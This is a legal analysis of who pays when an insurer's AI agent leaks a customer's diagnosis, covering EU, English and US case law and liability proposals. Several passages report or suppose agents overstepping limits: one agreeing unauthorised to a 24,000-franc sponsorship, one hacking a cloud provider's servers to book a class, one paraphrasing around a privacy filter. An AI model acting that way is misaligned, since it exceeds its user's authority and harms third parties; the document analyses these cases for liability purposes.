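Notifying a regulator of a breach does not compensate anyone. Suppose the customer with policy 5420, whose diagnosis the agent sent to a stranger, sues the insurer. The claim requires a failure by the insurer, a recognised harm, and a causal link between them. Courts in the EU, England and the United States differ on who has to prove the failure and what counts as harm, so the same claim could succeed in one place and fail in another.

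### An EU court

Article 82 of the GDPR lets the customer claim for material or non-material damage caused by an infringement. The main authority is *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2023. In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that personal data had appeared online. The attack affected more than six million people. One of them, whom the judgment calls VB, sued for 1,000 leva (about €510) over her fear that someone might misuse her data in future, or even blackmail, assault or kidnap her. A Sofia court dismissed her claim because outsiders had carried out the attack and she had not proved that the agency's security was lacking.

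On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU court how to read the GDPR. The answers were:

- A breach does not by itself prove that the controller's measures were inadequate. The GDPR requires controllers to reduce risks, not eliminate them, and a controller must have the chance to produce evidence.
- The controller has to prove that its security measures were appropriate.
- National courts must examine what the measures were, how the controller applied them and what effect they had in practice. An expert's report is not always necessary, and a court cannot treat one as automatically sufficient.
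- An attack by outsiders does not excuse the controller unless it proves that it was in no way responsible, for example because no failure of its own caused the damage.
- Fear of misuse can be non-material damage, but the national court must check that the fear is well founded for that person in those circumstances.

The burden of proof matters especially with agents because the customer cannot see the agent's settings, memory or test results. An insurer that cannot explain why its agent needed past customers' diagnoses would probably lose on this point. An insurer that had separated the agent's memory by customer, tested the separation and kept the results could still win, even though the letter went astray.

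A month later, in *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied these rules to a mistake much like the insurer's. Staff at an electronics shop gave a customer's contract, which included his bank details and income, to someone who had jumped the queue. The court held that such a mistake may indicate inadequate measures but does not prove it alone. Staff had recovered the papers within half an hour, and the other customer had not learned what was in them, so the court found the fear that someone might have copied them too hypothetical to count as damage. The insurer could use this ruling if the recipient deleted the email unread, but not if the recipient phoned to report receiving someone else's diagnosis.

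Often nobody can establish what a recipient read. In *AT, BT v PS GbR* (2024), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a tax adviser had posted a couple's tax return to their old address, where the new occupants opened the envelope. The couple claimed €15,000 in damages. The court confirmed that even slight damage can qualify for compensation, but the couple had to prove that they had suffered it.

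The Court of Justice of the European Union's *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025) is more helpful to claimants. A bank employee had sent a message about a job applicant's salary demands to the wrong person, a former colleague of the applicant. The court held that fear or annoyance can be damage if the claimant proves that the infringement caused those feelings and their negative consequences. It also held that the seriousness of the controller's fault cannot affect the amount awarded. The insurer's precautions therefore help determine whether it pays, but not how much. Awards may be small, and the applicant had won only €1,000 at first instance before losing it on appeal. An apology can sometimes be enough if national law allows it and the apology fully makes up for the harm.

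An insurer might argue that it had told the agent never to disclose diagnoses. In *juris* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a similar excuse from a company whose employee had not followed instructions, because a controller must ensure that its employees apply its instructions correctly. That reasoning relies partly on GDPR rules about natural persons, but it would be strange if using an agent instead of a clerk gave the insurer a better excuse. The claimant still lost when the case returned to Germany, where, as Freshfields reports, the court rejected the claim for loss of control.

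Whether loss of control over data is itself damage, or only a possible cause of damage, has been disputed for years. In *Brillen Rottler* (March 2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that damage includes loss of control, provided that the claimant actually suffered it and did not bring it about, so someone who hands over data just to manufacture a claim gets no compensation. Allnutt and Becker (2026), in *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU*, read this as recognising loss of control as a harm in itself, but think questions remain about what a claimant must show. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken the same view in November 2025, while acknowledging that the EU court's wording had been inconsistent.

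Ineta Ziemele, a judge at the EU court, has gone further. After hackers stole the data of 1.2 million people from Latvia's road traffic authority, she said on television that everyone affected had a right to compensation for moral harm, according to Daily Baltic's *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation* (2026). She was giving an interview, not a ruling, and her view fits poorly with *Brillen Rottler*, under which a court cannot presume damage from an infringement. The dispute may hardly matter for customer 5420, since most people could give convincing evidence of distress at a stranger reading their diagnosis.

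### An English court

English claimants rely on the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018. For several years their main obstacle was *Lloyd v Google* (2021). Richard Lloyd wanted to sue on behalf of about four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked without consent, and suggested £750 each in damages. The Supreme Court refused to let the claim proceed. It held that claimants under the Data Protection Act 1998 had to prove financial loss or distress, and that loss of control over personal data was not enough by itself. Lloyd had not tried to prove what happened to each person.

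Bates Wells' *data breach claims boosted* explains that lawyers had taken *Lloyd* to require a certain level of seriousness, although it concerned the older statute. The Court of Appeal's *Michael Farley & Anor v Paymaster (1836) Limited* (2025) removed that requirement for claims under the current law. In 2019 the administrator of the Sussex Police pension scheme posted about 750 officers' annual statements to out-of-date addresses. According to CIJ Europe's *England and Wales court of appeal lowers barrier for data protection claims*, the High Court struck out all but 14 of the 474 claims because the other claimants could not show that anyone had opened their letters. On an appeal by 432 claimants, the Court of Appeal held that they did not have to show this to establish an infringement.

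The harm also does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. St John's Buildings' *No threshold of seriousness of harm in data protection claims* reports that the judges followed the EU rulings and sent the claims back to a lower court to decide whether each officer's fears were well founded. EU judgments made after 2020 do not bind English courts, but judges may take them into account. English judges would probably also follow the EU court on the burden of proof, because the UK GDPR contains the same duty to demonstrate compliance.

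Customer 5420 has a stronger case than most of the officers because the stranger read the letter. The claim could still fail if the insurer proved that its safeguards were adequate or if the customer had no evidence of distress. Bevitt and McCormack, in *English Court of Appeal Rules on Compensation for Data Breaches*, expect modest awards even for successful claimants, and in small claims the winner usually recovers little of its legal costs. If the agent's faulty memory had exposed 300 customers, *Lloyd* would also make it hard for one person to claim damages for all of them without evidence about each.

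Bevitt and McCormack also point out that many of the officers said the letters notifying them of the mistake had triggered their fears. Where the law requires notification, an insurer that stayed silent to avoid causing such fears would commit a further infringement. It is better to explain exactly what leaked and to whom, since that leaves the customer less to imagine.

The customer could add a claim for misuse of private information, a separate wrong for which English courts can compensate loss of control even without distress. Travers Smith's *No seriousness threshold for data protection claims* notes that this claim has a seriousness threshold, but a diagnosis would probably meet it. In *Warren v DSG Retail*, the judge threw out such a claim because the retailer had failed to stop hackers but had not used the data itself. The insurer would find that argument harder to make because its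 own agent sent the letter.

### A US federal court

An American version of this claim might never reach a federal court. Unless the customer sues under a federal statute, the parties must normally come from different states and have more than $75,000 at stake, and a claim over one misdirected letter is unlikely to be worth that much. A class action can qualify if it has at least 100 members and more than $5 million at stake in total. Suppose, then, that the agent's memory exposed the diagnoses of 20,000 customers.

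Each claimant must also have standing, the US constitutional requirement of a real injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit reporting company had wrongly marked people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The class had 8,185 members, but TransUnion had sent misleading reports to businesses about only 1,853 of them. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only those 1,853 could seek damages over the inaccurate alerts. An intangible harm counts if it closely resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognised, such as damage to reputation or disclosure of private information. A risk of future harm does not by itself support a claim for damages.

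The customers would therefore do best to argue that the disclosure itself harmed them, but even that may fail if only one stranger saw each letter. In *Hunstein v. Preferred Collection* (2022), a debt collector gave the company that printed its letters details of a man's debt for his son's medical care. The full Eleventh Circuit found no concrete harm because the information had not become public. By that reasoning, sending a file to a model provider would rarely count as concrete harm, and sending it to one other customer might not either. The customers could reply that a breach of medical confidence has never required disclosure to many people.

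Federal appeals courts also disagree about whether people can sue because they fear future misuse of their data. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), the Third Circuit let a former employee sue after hackers had put stolen data on the dark web. The Second Circuit went somewhat further in *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), treating the exposure of a Social Security number to an unauthorised person as a concrete harm although the claimant did not allege that anyone had used it. The Eleventh Circuit has looked for evidence of misuse, and in *Green-Cooper v. Brinker* (2023) it accepted the sale of card details on the dark web as such evidence. Most of these cases depend on criminals having taken the data. An agent that accidentally sends a letter to an honest stranger creates little risk of identity theft, so these precedents help less with claims about over-sharing than with claims about prompt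 injection.

Statutory damages solve part of the problem, because the claimant does not have to put a price on the harm. At California's current rates of $107 to $799 per member, which apply until the next adjustment in January 2027, a gym chain whose agent exposed the medical information of 20,000 members could owe between $2.14 million and about $16 million. Members must first give the company 30 days to cure the violation, but improving security after a breach does not count as a cure. Under the statute, unlike the GDPR, judges setting the amount must consider how serious and wilful the company's misconduct was.

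Claimants suing in federal court must show standing even when a statute provides a fixed sum in damages, as the claimants in TransUnion had to. State courts are not subject to the same constitutional limit, and many will hear claims that a federal court cannot. If a deployer moves a case from state to federal court and then argues that nobody was injured, the federal court may simply send it back.

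State statutes can have a similar limit. California's medical confidentiality law allows $1,000 per patient for a negligent release of records. After a thief stole a computer with the records of about four million patients, Sutter Health faced potential damages of $4 billion. A state appeal court dismissed the case in 2014 because the plaintiffs had not alleged that anyone had looked at the records.

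### Inferring fault from the event

In an American negligence claim, the customers bear the burden of proof, but they might ask the court to infer carelessness under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not explain why it fell, but barrels do not usually fall if people handle them carefully, and the defendant controlled the warehouse. English and American courts still apply broadly the same conditions.

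If an insurer's AI agent sends a customer's diagnosis to the wrong person, that error alone does not establish that the insurer was careless. The insurer controls the agent's memory and file access but not the supplier's model, and even a careful insurer's agent will make some mistakes. Suppose a well-run agent misdirects one letter in 100,000 and a badly run one misdirects 100 in 100,000. A single error in a year of 100,000 letters would then suggest good care, if anything, while 100 errors would be strong evidence against the insurer. The customer therefore needs to know how many similar errors there were, and only the insurer is likely to have that figure.

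Some errors are stronger evidence of fault than others. If the agent attached the entire file of someone unconnected to the case, a court could reasonably infer that the insurer had not restricted its access. This inference does not depend on how the model works, because ordinary software could have blocked the agent from opening that file.

In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from surgery with an injured shoulder and could not say which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The Supreme Court of California required all of them to explain their conduct. An insurer's customers might ask a court to require the same of the insurer, its model provider and its tool vendor. However, courts have applied *Ybarra* cautiously, and companies that deal with each other by contract do not closely resemble a surgical team with sole charge of an unconscious patient.

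### Missing logs

If the insurer has no log of the agent's memory searches, the consequences depend on who bears the burden of proof. Under the GDPR, the missing log mainly disadvantages the insurer, which must show that its measures were appropriate.

Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit but lost because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them. If the records are irreplaceable and their loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge may tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. An insurer that deleted its logs under a normal 30-day schedule, before anyone complained, would usually avoid that instruction. An insurer that let the deletion continue after a customer threatened to sue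 would risk an order to repair the harm, though carelessness alone would not justify the harshest sanctions.

The rule does not cover logs that the insurer never created. English law has a better approach to missing records in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), where a seaman's widow claimed for his hearing loss. His employer should have measured the noise on its ships but had not. The Court of Appeal held that when a defendant's breach of duty has made a claim hard to prove, a judge should view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The same approach would suit a claim against an insurer that let an agent send medical information without recording what the agent read. But it depends on the insurer having a duty to keep that record, and the law does not clearly require one for every office agent.

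### Causation when the agent may not repeat the error

Even careless conduct leads to liability only if it caused the harm. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened anyway. One correct reply on a rerun proves little, but an expert can compare error rates over many runs. If r₁ is the leak rate with the suspected fault and r₀ the rate without it, the probability that the fault caused a particular leak is at least:

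(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

This exceeds one half when the fault more than doubles the leak rate. Suppose that the insurer had left the memory on and that the model provider had recently updated the model. An expert runs 10,000 test letters in each of four set-ups, with these invented results:

| Model | Memory | Leaks in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Off | 10 |
| New | Off | 20 |
| Old | On | 40 |
| New | On | 200 |

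With the new model, switching the memory off would have prevented at least 90% of the leaks. With the memory on, keeping the old model would have prevented at least 80%. The figures add up to more than 100% because many leaks required both the new model and the memory. The insurer therefore cannot avoid liability by blaming the update. Whether the provider must also pay depends on whether it was at fault, and many American states would limit each company's liability to its own share.

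Courts may hesitate to rely on such figures alone. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), an asbestos case, several UK Supreme Court judges were wary of deciding causation purely on statistics. The agent's figures are better than most because the expert can change one setting at a time, which nobody can do with a patient's past exposure to asbestos. Their reliability still depends on the quality of the logs and the test letters.

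Herbosch compares causation in AI cases to medical malpractice, where a patient might not have recovered even with proper treatment, and argues that tort law needs only targeted changes. Similar uncertainty weakens claims based on a lack of human approval. If clerks would have caught only 40% of wrong letters, the customer cannot show that approval would probably have prevented this one. Courts in some American states award patients partial damages for a lost chance of recovery, but the House of Lords refused to do so in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). An English negligence claimant should therefore rely on a precaution that would probably have worked, such as switching off the memory. Under the GDPR, the insurer would have to prove that its failure did not cause the damage, so this uncertainty would count against it.

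### The revised Product Liability Directive

Under product liability law, claimants do not have to prove carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, and member states had to write it into national law by that date. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products and expressly treats software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, as a product. Free, open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when judging whether it is defective.

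The directive is aimed mainly at suppliers. A deployer can become a manufacturer by substantially modifying an agent or developing one for its own use, but not by buying a finished one. The directive could therefore cover an insurer that built its own mail agent on a supplier's model, as well as the supplier, whose model is a component of the agent.

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but disclosure orders and presumptions can make this considerably easier. If claimants present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. If technical complexity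 makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court must presume them if the claimant shows they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules would suit cases where nobody can reproduce the agent's errors, but they will seldom help someone whose diagnosis has leaked. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. According to its recitals, privacy infringements do not by themselves create liability. A family could therefore claim if an agent wiped their photographs, but normally not if it showed the photographs to a stranger. If customer 5420 developed a diagnosed depressive illness after the disclosure, they might have a claim, but a court would first have to accept that an agent's tendency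 to disclose diagnoses is a safety defect.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The withdrawal matters less for customer 5420 than for people whom AI harms in other ways, because a mail agent would probably not have been high-risk and the GDPR already requires the insurer to prove that its safeguards were appropriate.

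## Proposals for duties specific to agents

Since the European Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, most proposals for liability rules specific to agents have come from legal scholars, working groups and a few American legislators. The proposals disagree about who should pay when customer 1187 receives customer 5420's diagnosis, but hardly any would make the agent itself liable. Herbosch points out that an agent with legal personality would need its own assets and a human to represent it. Shruti Rajagopalan also rejects personhood, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question or replace. An agent may have no such officeholder. Personhood for the agent would not help customer 5420 either,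 because the customer can already sue the insurer, which has money to pay damages.

### The Reasonable Agent Standard

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) addresses harm that the user did not choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. In one reported case, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed without his authorisation to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship.

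Yao proposes a standard of care for developers, the Reasonable Agent Standard, which requires four features:

- **Confirmation gates:** the agent describes any high-risk action and waits for approval. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect third parties, or have significant financial or legal consequences.
- **Epistemic transparency:** the agent shows its sources and its uncertainty when someone might rely on its advice.
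- **Runtime grounding:** the system checks during long tasks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, for example by limiting tool calls or asking the user to renew permissions.
- **Forensic logging:** the company that controls the logging keeps tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions.

A court can more easily check whether these features exist than judge whether a model's output was reasonable. If logs are missing, Yao would let the court draw an adverse inference or shift the burden of proof to the company that controlled them. This would help when a company never created the records, a situation the American rule on lost evidence does not cover.

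The insurer's letter disclosed a third party's health data and could not be retracted, so under this standard the agent should have asked for approval before sending it. A supplier that offered no way to hold such letters for approval would not have met the standard. If the insurer had knowingly turned off the approval step, its share of the blame could increase. Yao would still not let a general "autonomous mode" excuse a supplier for every serious act that followed, and customer 5420 never agreed to any of these arrangements.

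A gate works only if the software classifies the action as high-risk. If the model wrongly treats customer 5420's diagnosis as part of customer 1187's claim, the reply will look routine. The gate would need a simpler trigger, such as the presence of any health data or a memory search that returned another customer's case.

Yao acknowledges that people may get used to confirmation gates and stop reading them, and the experiments on human approval suggest that they will. Yao therefore proposes concentrating checks at foreseeable high-risk points. This is sensible, but it makes the standard harder to apply, because a court then has to decide both whether a gate existed and whether it worked.

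Yao's comparison between users and people who hire independent contractors is also hard to apply to the insurer. Someone who specifies only the result usually isn't liable for a contractor's methods, so Yao would move liability from users who do the same towards the developer or deployer. But the insurer is both a user and a deployer, since it sets the goal and configures the agent. The comparison does fit a sole trader who buys a finished agent and doesn't change its settings.

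Mukherjee and Chang would use similar evidence to divide blame among the developer, any company that adapted the model, the deployer and the user. They propose a graph that links each of them to the events that caused the harm. For the misdirected letter, the graph would include the memory search, the provider's latest update and the manager who authorised unattended replies. The court would still have to decide how much each contributed.

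### Objective standards for the people behind the agent

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that these rules could shield the use of AI from liability, because current agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. They propose judging the people who design, deploy and use agents by objective standards, as negligence law already does. They argue that companies should bear the costs of the risks they impose on others, and that a court could examine the decision to use AI in the first place.

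An objective standard would change little for customer 5420's negligence claim. It could matter more under a statute that requires knowledge, such as the computer crime law in the nonprofit's suit against OpenAI. A court would ask whether the company had taken reasonable care to prevent the break-in, instead of whether an employee knew about it. But legislatures often require knowledge because the penalties are severe, and few people would want to imprison an engineer for an ordinary mistake. One solution is to use the objective standard for compensation and keep requiring knowledge for crimes.

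In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They cite experiments in which agents persisted with goals and formed strategies. They do not think treating conduct as intentional requires giving the agent legal personhood.

The two approaches would differ if the insurer's filter blocked customer 5420's name and the agent wrote "another patient with your injury" instead. Gervais and Nay's factors might lead a court to treat the evasion as intentional. Ayres and Balkin's approach would have the court ask whether the insurer should have had a better filter. That question seems more useful for a compensation claim because it concerns something the insurer could have changed.

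O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that developers design agents to obey the law. They are concerned about agents doing things that would be illegal if a human did them. Their proposal seems better suited to preventing hacking than over-sharing, because an agent trained to refuse unlawful disclosures would still send a diagnosis to the wrong customer if the model attributed it to that customer.

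### Dividing liability between developers and deployers

Herbosch would make developers strictly liable for the harm their agents cause, even if they had been careful. Exceptions would apply where a deployer had made an informed, voluntary choice to accept the risk, or where the agent brought large benefits to society that its developer could not charge for. Deployers would remain liable only for negligence, but the care expected of them would increase with their knowledge. For a simple tool whose limits the deployer fully understood, the standard would be close to strict liability. People who never chose the agent, like customer 5420, could claim against both the developer and the deployer.

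Herbosch argues that under American product liability law, courts would usually treat a wrong output as a design defect and ask whether the design was reasonable, which often leaves the victim or the deployer with the cost. To address this weakness, Herbosch suggests classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which developers are strictly liable.

If the insurer knew that its agent's memory would show the model other customers' cases, it would probably have to pay for the misdirected letter. It would have a stronger defense if the provider had released an update that caused five times as many leaks, as in the invented test results, without warning anyone. The insurer could not have made an informed choice about that risk, so the provider should bear more of the cost.

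If the standard of care rises with what a deployer knows, deployers may have another reason not to investigate their agents' faults. Herbosch's scheme gives developers a reason to inform their customers, because an informed deployer takes on more of the liability. But a developer could then send 200 pages of warnings and blame the deployer for everything in them. Herbosch partly addresses this by expecting less of deployers when an agent is too complex for them to understand fully. Courts should also consider what a deployer could easily have discovered, as the Sedona Conference's test does.

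### Loyalty and confidentiality

In a 2016 article on "information fiduciaries", Balkin argued that online companies should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Users depend on these companies, give them sensitive information and cannot easily monitor how they use it, much as people depend on doctors and lawyers. Balkin's proposal comes closer to requiring a company to put its users' interests ahead of its own, which reasonable care does not require. In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017), Balkin applied the idea to companies that use algorithms to make decisions about people.

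A duty of loyalty would matter most for personal assistants. An agent that reads someone's mail and books their travel could keep all the data secure and still choose the hotel that pays its supplier the highest commission. The duty would add little to customer 5420's claim, because the insurer gained nothing from the leak and already owes duties to keep the diagnosis safe. It would be more useful if the insurer's agent noticed a new baby in a claims letter and added the family to a sales list. A witness named in the file is not the insurer's client, and could rely only on the more limited duty to the public that Balkin proposes, which is a duty not to shift the harms of algorithmic decisions onto others.

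Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a company that makes its money by tracking users cannot easily be loyal to both groups. They also feared that the proposal would distract from reforms aimed at the companies' size and business models. Balkin replied in 2020 that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders.

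This reply addresses the conflict in company law but not the financial temptation. An agent sold for a monthly fee creates less temptation than a free one that earns commissions. For agents that handle personal affairs, a specific ban on undisclosed commissions might work better than a general duty of loyalty because it would be easier to enforce.

### Fault or strict liability

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) uses a hypothetical case to compare fault-based and strict liability. It summarises discussions among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and does not recommend a particular policy.

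Alice tells her computer-use agent, which clicks and types on a screen as a person would, to book a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. She has also told it to ask before taking any high-impact action. The agent needs a document stored with a cloud provider whose service is down for maintenance. In its recorded reasoning, the agent notes that Alice is asleep and that the class may fill up. It hacks into the provider's servers and accidentally makes other people's documents public. Some of those people become victims of identity theft.

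A negligence claim by these victims could fail if the company that supplied the agent did not have a close enough relationship with them to owe them a duty, if everyone involved took reasonable precautions, or if a court found hacking too remote from booking a class. Remoteness would be less of a problem for customer 5420, because the disclosure of personal data is a foreseeable type of harm.

The group considered a form of strict liability that would let victims claim against any of several companies, such as the model developer, the agent's supplier and the deployer, which would then divide the cost among themselves. Alternatively, the law could name one company to pay first. Under strict liability, Customer 5420 could rely on the letter itself and would not need an expert to compare error rates with the memory on and off.

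The group disagreed about whether this would be wise. Some members worried that users would become careless, and that companies that had invested in testing would be treated like those that had not. The second worry seems overstated, because a company that tests well should have fewer accidents to pay for. A stronger objection is that harm from an agent can spread unpredictably, which makes total liability hard to estimate. The group discussed capping damages, covering only high-risk or consumer uses, or limiting claims to people within one or two steps of the agent. Customer 5420 would be one step away. If the stranger passed on the diagnosis and a relative lost a job as a result, the relative would be further away and might get nothing.

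IMDA's paper does not cover data protection law, where Reed and colleagues find a standard between strict liability and ordinary care. They describe the GDPR as outcome-based because, as written, it requires a controller to achieve the required result, whatever the reason for failure. Online content rules, by contrast, require platforms to use care and skill in reducing risks. This difference was at issue when the Dutch tax authority's automated system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected of fraud. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected the authority's argument that no human had decided to discriminate.

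In practice, the outcome-based standard is less strict than it appears. Regulators are more lenient towards organisations that follow their guidance, and find it difficult to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. Reed and colleagues describe the result as "due diligence", which is more demanding than reasonable care but less than an absolute duty. The EU court's ruling on the Bulgarian tax agency supports a similar view of data security. An insurer that kept good records and misdirected one letter would probably have to fix the fault but avoid a large fine.

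### Identifiers, mandates, certificates and insurance

Even strict liability does not help a victim who cannot find out whose agent caused the harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes an independent registry that links every agent to at least one identified person or company. Each agent would also have a mandate, a machine-readable record of its legal authority, and software would check the agent's actions against the mandate as the agent worked.

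Customer 5420 already knows which company sent the letter, so the registry would not help. The mandate might help, but only with limits that software can check mechanically, such as which file the agent may open.

The people most likely to cause harm may be the least likely to register their agents. Blycha and colleagues suggest that organisations admit only registered agents to their systems. A clinic could do this for its booking service, but an insurer that accepts email from the public often cannot tell whether a person or an agent wrote a message.

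Standard log formats would be a more modest improvement. Yao calls for them, along with tamper-evident storage and rules on who handles the evidence. Standard formats would let a claimant's expert read the insurer's log without deciphering a supplier's private format. A small deployer could also keep usable records when it changed suppliers.

Certification could help deployers that lack the skills to test an agent themselves. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents introduced in 2025, combines independent testing with insurance. An early version of a California bill, SB 813, would have given certified developers a defence against some claims for personal injury and property damage. But a certificate covers only the version tested. If the insurer added its own memory store, a certificate for the supplier's original product would be weak evidence that the combined system was safe. Certification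 should therefore count as evidence of care, but it should not protect a deployer from all liability.

Compulsory insurance would make victims more likely to receive compensation. Herbosch supports it where an agent's benefits spread widely, so that the people who benefit share the cost of accidents. Yao warns that insured companies may become less careful unless their premiums depend on their safeguards, and suggests using interaction logs to set those premiums. Blycha and colleagues think that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents unless it came with insurance and a way to trace responsibility.

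Insurers may not want to cover AI agents. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. But HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, introduced AI liability cover for small businesses that March. If most insurers excluded agents, a law requiring cover would effectively ban many small businesses from using them.

### American bills and standards

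California's section 1714.46 removes a legal defense but does not define what a careful company must do. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over careless design, inadequate warnings or unreasonably dangerous defects. Its definition of AI includes software that takes actions, so the bill could cover an agent's unintended actions.

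Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. An insurer that had only switched on a supplier's memory feature could argue that it had done neither, but that would be harder to argue for an insurer that had built its own memory store. The bill would also restrict contract terms that let developers avoid liability to deployers, which would mainly help small businesses.

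NIST began several projects on AI agents in early 2026. In January, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for information on how to secure agents. In February, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry standards and research on security and identity. Its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper that month on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions. A separate project adapts NIST's existing catalogue of security controls to single agents and groups of agents.

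NIST's standards are voluntary, and these projects do not decide who pays for a leak. They could still affect court cases by giving claimants and defendants a more specific standard than general security practice to judge a deployer against. They could also matter in states such as Ohio, where a business can gain a legal defence by following a NIST framework.

### Unavoidable accidents and small deployers

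The choice between these rules matters most when everyone has been careful. Suppose an insurer has taken every worthwhile precaution and one letter in 100,000 still goes to the wrong person, causing £2,000 of harm. If it sends 100,000 letters a year, strict liability for these errors would cost it about £2,000 a year. A broker that sends 1,000 letters would pay £20 a year on average. Neither amount would deter anyone from using an agent, and customers would avoid an expensive argument about fault.

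A hidden fault that exposed 2,000 files would cost £4 million at £2,000 per file. The insurer could probably survive that, but a ten-person broker could not.

| Rule | Who bears an unavoidable loss | Likely effect on a small broker |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable Agent Standard | Usually the victim; the developer if the agent abandoned its task | Manageable if the supplier builds in the four features |
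| Objective standard of reasonable care | The victim | Much the same care as with human clerks |
| Herbosch's division | Usually the developer | Favourable, unless the broker knew the risk well |
| Duty of loyalty | The victim | Little cost unless the broker profits from customers' data |
| Strict liability for deployers | The deployer | Possible bankruptcy after one large leak |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Everyone who pays premiums | A predictable cost, if cover is available |

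Contracts may change these results. IMDA expects companies with more bargaining power to push losses onto smaller ones under either fault-based or strict liability. A law that made the model provider pay first would do little for the broker if the provider's standard terms required the broker to reimburse it. Strict liability for developers would therefore need to include limits on such terms, like those in the AI LEAD Act.

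Small deployers also need better information about the agents they buy. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators could issue guidance on what users of AI should obtain from their suppliers. If that guidance covered leak rates, known failures and recent model changes, a provider could publish this information once for all its customers, and the broker would not have to request it individually.
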